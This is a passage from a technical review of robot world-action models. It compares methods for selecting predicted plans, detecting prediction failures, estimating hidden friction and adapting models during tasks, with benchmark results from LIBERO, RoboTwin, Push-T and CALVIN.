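*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) presents WISE, which adds up three scores for each of four candidates. The first score measures whether the actions stay within the robot's physical limits. The second uses an inverse dynamics model to check whether the predicted video and the proposed actions correspond to the same movement. The third comes from a separate model that estimates how much progress the final predicted frame shows.

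On standard LIBERO, WISE raised DreamZero's success rate from 75.1% to 78.3%, compared with 75.9% for Ruan and colleagues' method. On ten simulated RoboLab tasks, it raised the success rate of another WAM, Cosmos 3 Edge, from 6.0% to 24.0% (from 3 to 12 successes in 50 episodes). WISE's lead of two successes over the next-best selector could easily be due to chance.

WISE needs an inverse dynamics model for each type of robot, and the one for RoboLab learned from 21,000 real recordings. WISE also makes episodes take about 3.4 times as long, with the average on RoboLab rising from 15 minutes to 51. The DreamZero model had already trained on LIBERO. Ahmed and colleagues report no separate results for changed lighting, cameras or physics.

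They also note that a candidate's video can agree with its actions and still be wrong about what will happen. If the actions close and lift the gripper and the video shows this, the two agree, even if the video wrongly shows the mug rising too.

World-Coherent Decoding uses past outcomes to improve later choices. At first, it favors videos that LingBot-VA assigns a high probability and actions that needed little correction during denoising. After each chunk, it records how far the chosen prediction was from the outcome. It then trains a small network to forecast that error from information available before the robot acts. This requires no labels and leaves the WAM unchanged, but the robot must attempt the same task repeatedly.

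In RoboTwin's randomized scenes, the method raised success from 55.8% to 60.9% for a version of LingBot-VA that had seen relatively few such scenes in training. For a version trained extensively on them, success rose only from 91.6% to 92.3%. For the version with less of this training, choosing by video probability alone gave 55.4% success, no better than the original model, while choosing by forecast error alone gave 59.3%. Comparing forecasts with real outcomes evidently provided information that the model's own probabilities did not.

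Zhang, Ito and colleagues also tested a real arm under coloured light, camera blur and clutter that were absent from its training. They describe cases where their method succeeded and the original model failed, but report no success rates.

### Replanning when the prediction fails

A robot can also keep its chosen plan until new images show that the plan has stopped working. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a small verifier to Motus, a model that predicts 64 actions and the accompanying video. During execution, the verifier receives the latest camera image, the predicted video, the remaining actions and the instruction. It scores whether the remaining actions will still work, and the robot replans if the score falls below 0.5.

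The verifier learned from successful and failed attempts, and from demonstrations that the researchers had corrupted, for example by adding noise or reversing the gripper commands. These are its results in randomized RoboTwin scenes and on six real tasks with a two-armed robot:

| Execution | RoboTwin success, % | Time, s | WAM calls | Real success, % | Time, s | WAM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
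| 16 actions at a time | 85.7 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 65.8 | 84.4 | 25.4 |
| 64 actions at a time | 87.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 61.7 | 38.8 | 6.4 |
| Up to 64 actions, with verifier | 88.2 | 16.2 | 1.7 | 75.0 | 41.1 | 6.6 |

Planning longer chunks accounts for most of the time saved. The verifier itself adds 0.8 points in simulation and 13.3 on the real robot, which is the difference between the last two rows. The real-robot score for each task is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 trials per task. The 13.3-point gain is probably not due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

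Each check takes only 0.015 seconds because the verifier reuses features the WAM already computed. The size of a visual change is a poor guide to whether it affects the task. A cruder rule, which replans when the predicted and real latents differ too much, scored 85.4% in the randomized scenes, lower than executing 64 actions without any check.

The verifier's success rate was almost the same in RoboTwin's clean scenes (88.9%) as in its randomized ones, so the randomized scenes were probably familiar from training. The real-robot tests did not deliberately change the conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training examples may not cover the full range of real failures.

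### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Another common warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained models, which should be largest where training data were scarce. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three DINO-WM predictors on Push-T. They changed the simulator partway through an attempt and compared each measure with its value in an identical attempt without the change:

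| Change | Error in predicted physical state | Mismatch with next image | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the models' predictions became much less accurate but closer to one another. An alarm based on disagreement between the predictions flagged only 2% of these attempts, fewer than the 5% it would flag by mistake in normal conditions. A lighting change, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

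The predictors receive the pusher's velocity as a number but must infer the block's motion from images. Khan and Šiljak altered these inputs and found that the predictors used the block's position but did not use its response to earlier pushes, which was the only evidence that the floor was slippery. Since none of the three models used this evidence, training more models of the same kind would not help.

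Disagreement was more useful in familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell almost to zero over the long imagined sequences that a planner relies on to compare actions.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found the same weakness in a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble uncertainty stayed low there, but the mismatch between predicted and observed latents rose.

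Their safety filter becomes more cautious as that mismatch grows. It draws a region around the next predicted latent, enlarges it after large errors, and judges the action by the least safe point inside it. If that point is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over. In their example, this steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit when using the other filters. The filter needs no recordings from the slippery zone, but it can react only after the car has entered the zone and prediction errors have appeared.

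*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a video model to estimate its confidence in each small region of a predicted frame, and reports that this detects unfamiliar conditions on real robots. Before anything has moved, such an estimate can indicate that the outcome is uncertain, but it can't identify a hidden change in friction.

### Estimating hidden physics from recent motion

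Detecting a mismatch is easier than finding its cause. In the example of the sliding block, three positions are enough to calculate friction. If x₀, x₁ and x₂ are positions measured at intervals of Δt while the block slides freely, then

μ = (2x₁ − x₀ − x₂) / (g × Δt²)

Small measurement errors can greatly affect the estimate of μ. If each position is off by up to a millimetre, the estimate can be wrong by 0.04 when measurements are a tenth of a second apart, and by 0.37 when they come from consecutive frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Only the longer interval is enough to distinguish μ = 0.25 from μ = 0.5.

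A neural network could learn to make such estimates without changing its weights at run time, but it would need training data in which friction varies. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) report a possible example from a simulated maze. When they made the agent five times lighter, their unchanged planner's success rate fell only from 84.0% to 82.0%. With 20 times the damping, it fell to 76.0%. They suspect that the model inferred the new dynamics from its three-frame history. This test may be easier than Khan and Šiljak's because the change affected the agent's own movement, not an object it pushed.

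### Updating the model during a task

AdaJEPA also updates the model itself. After each action, it compares the predicted latent with the observed one and adjusts a few layers in a single training step, using the five most recent transitions. The update adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, and the model returns to its original weights before the next task. Wang, Bounou and colleagues tested it in simulation under distribution shifts, including new block shapes, corrupted images and unfamiliar mazes. In the mazes, the best version raised the success rate from 49.3% to 70.7%.

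Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, point out that the robot learns only from the actions it chooses. If it keeps pushing a block from the left, the model may predict those pushes perfectly and still be wrong about the push from the right that would solve the task. Their method, OpTTA, therefore trains the model on

L = L_pred + α × L_plan

where L_pred is the error on recent transitions, L_plan is the predicted distance from the goal averaged over the planner's candidate plans, and α sets the balance between them. The added term makes those plans look more promising. The robot is then more likely to try one, and if it fails, the outcome corrects the model. These are some of the success rates in per cent when only the predictor adapts:

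| Simulated test | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, corrupted images (LeWM) | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Push-T, new colours | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| New block shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze, changed mass or damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Two rooms, corrupted images (LeWM) | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Across eight such settings, OpTTA gained 13.5 points on average and AdaJEPA 6.9. Both lowered performance on the two-room task, and Mete and colleagues don't know why. OpTTA adds about 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per plan for the smaller models but 2.3 seconds for DINO-WM. Part of its gain isn't specific to distribution shift, since it also raised LeWM's success on unaltered Push-T from 80.0% to 92.0%.

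*Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) keeps the pretrained encoder and predictor fixed and updates only small modules added to them.

*WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model before the task begins. The robot explores the new scene with random instructions, and the model trains on the resulting videos and actions. Training updates the network shared by world modelling and action prediction but leaves the final action-producing part fixed. Adaptation takes about eight minutes per task on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot carries out five instructions in a row, and two minutes per scene elsewhere.

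After this training, the average number of instructions completed on the standard CALVIN benchmark rose from 3.87 to 3.93, and success on ten tasks from LIBERO, another standard benchmark, rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. The only added disturbance was image noise, under which the adapted model scored 78.0% on LIBERO. Wan and colleagues didn't test the method with a different mass or friction, although they present it as a response to changed dynamics.

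The best evidence that a real robot can adapt to hidden physics is still the box-pushing experiment by Suliga and colleagues, in which the robot learned to handle a hidden weight from three practice episodes. A failed push in this task only turns the box. OpTTA's optimism also suits tasks like this, because failed attempts do little harm and supply useful data. Cao and Bansal's filter responds to the same prediction errors by making the robot more cautious, which is safer when the object is a full mug near the edge of the table.
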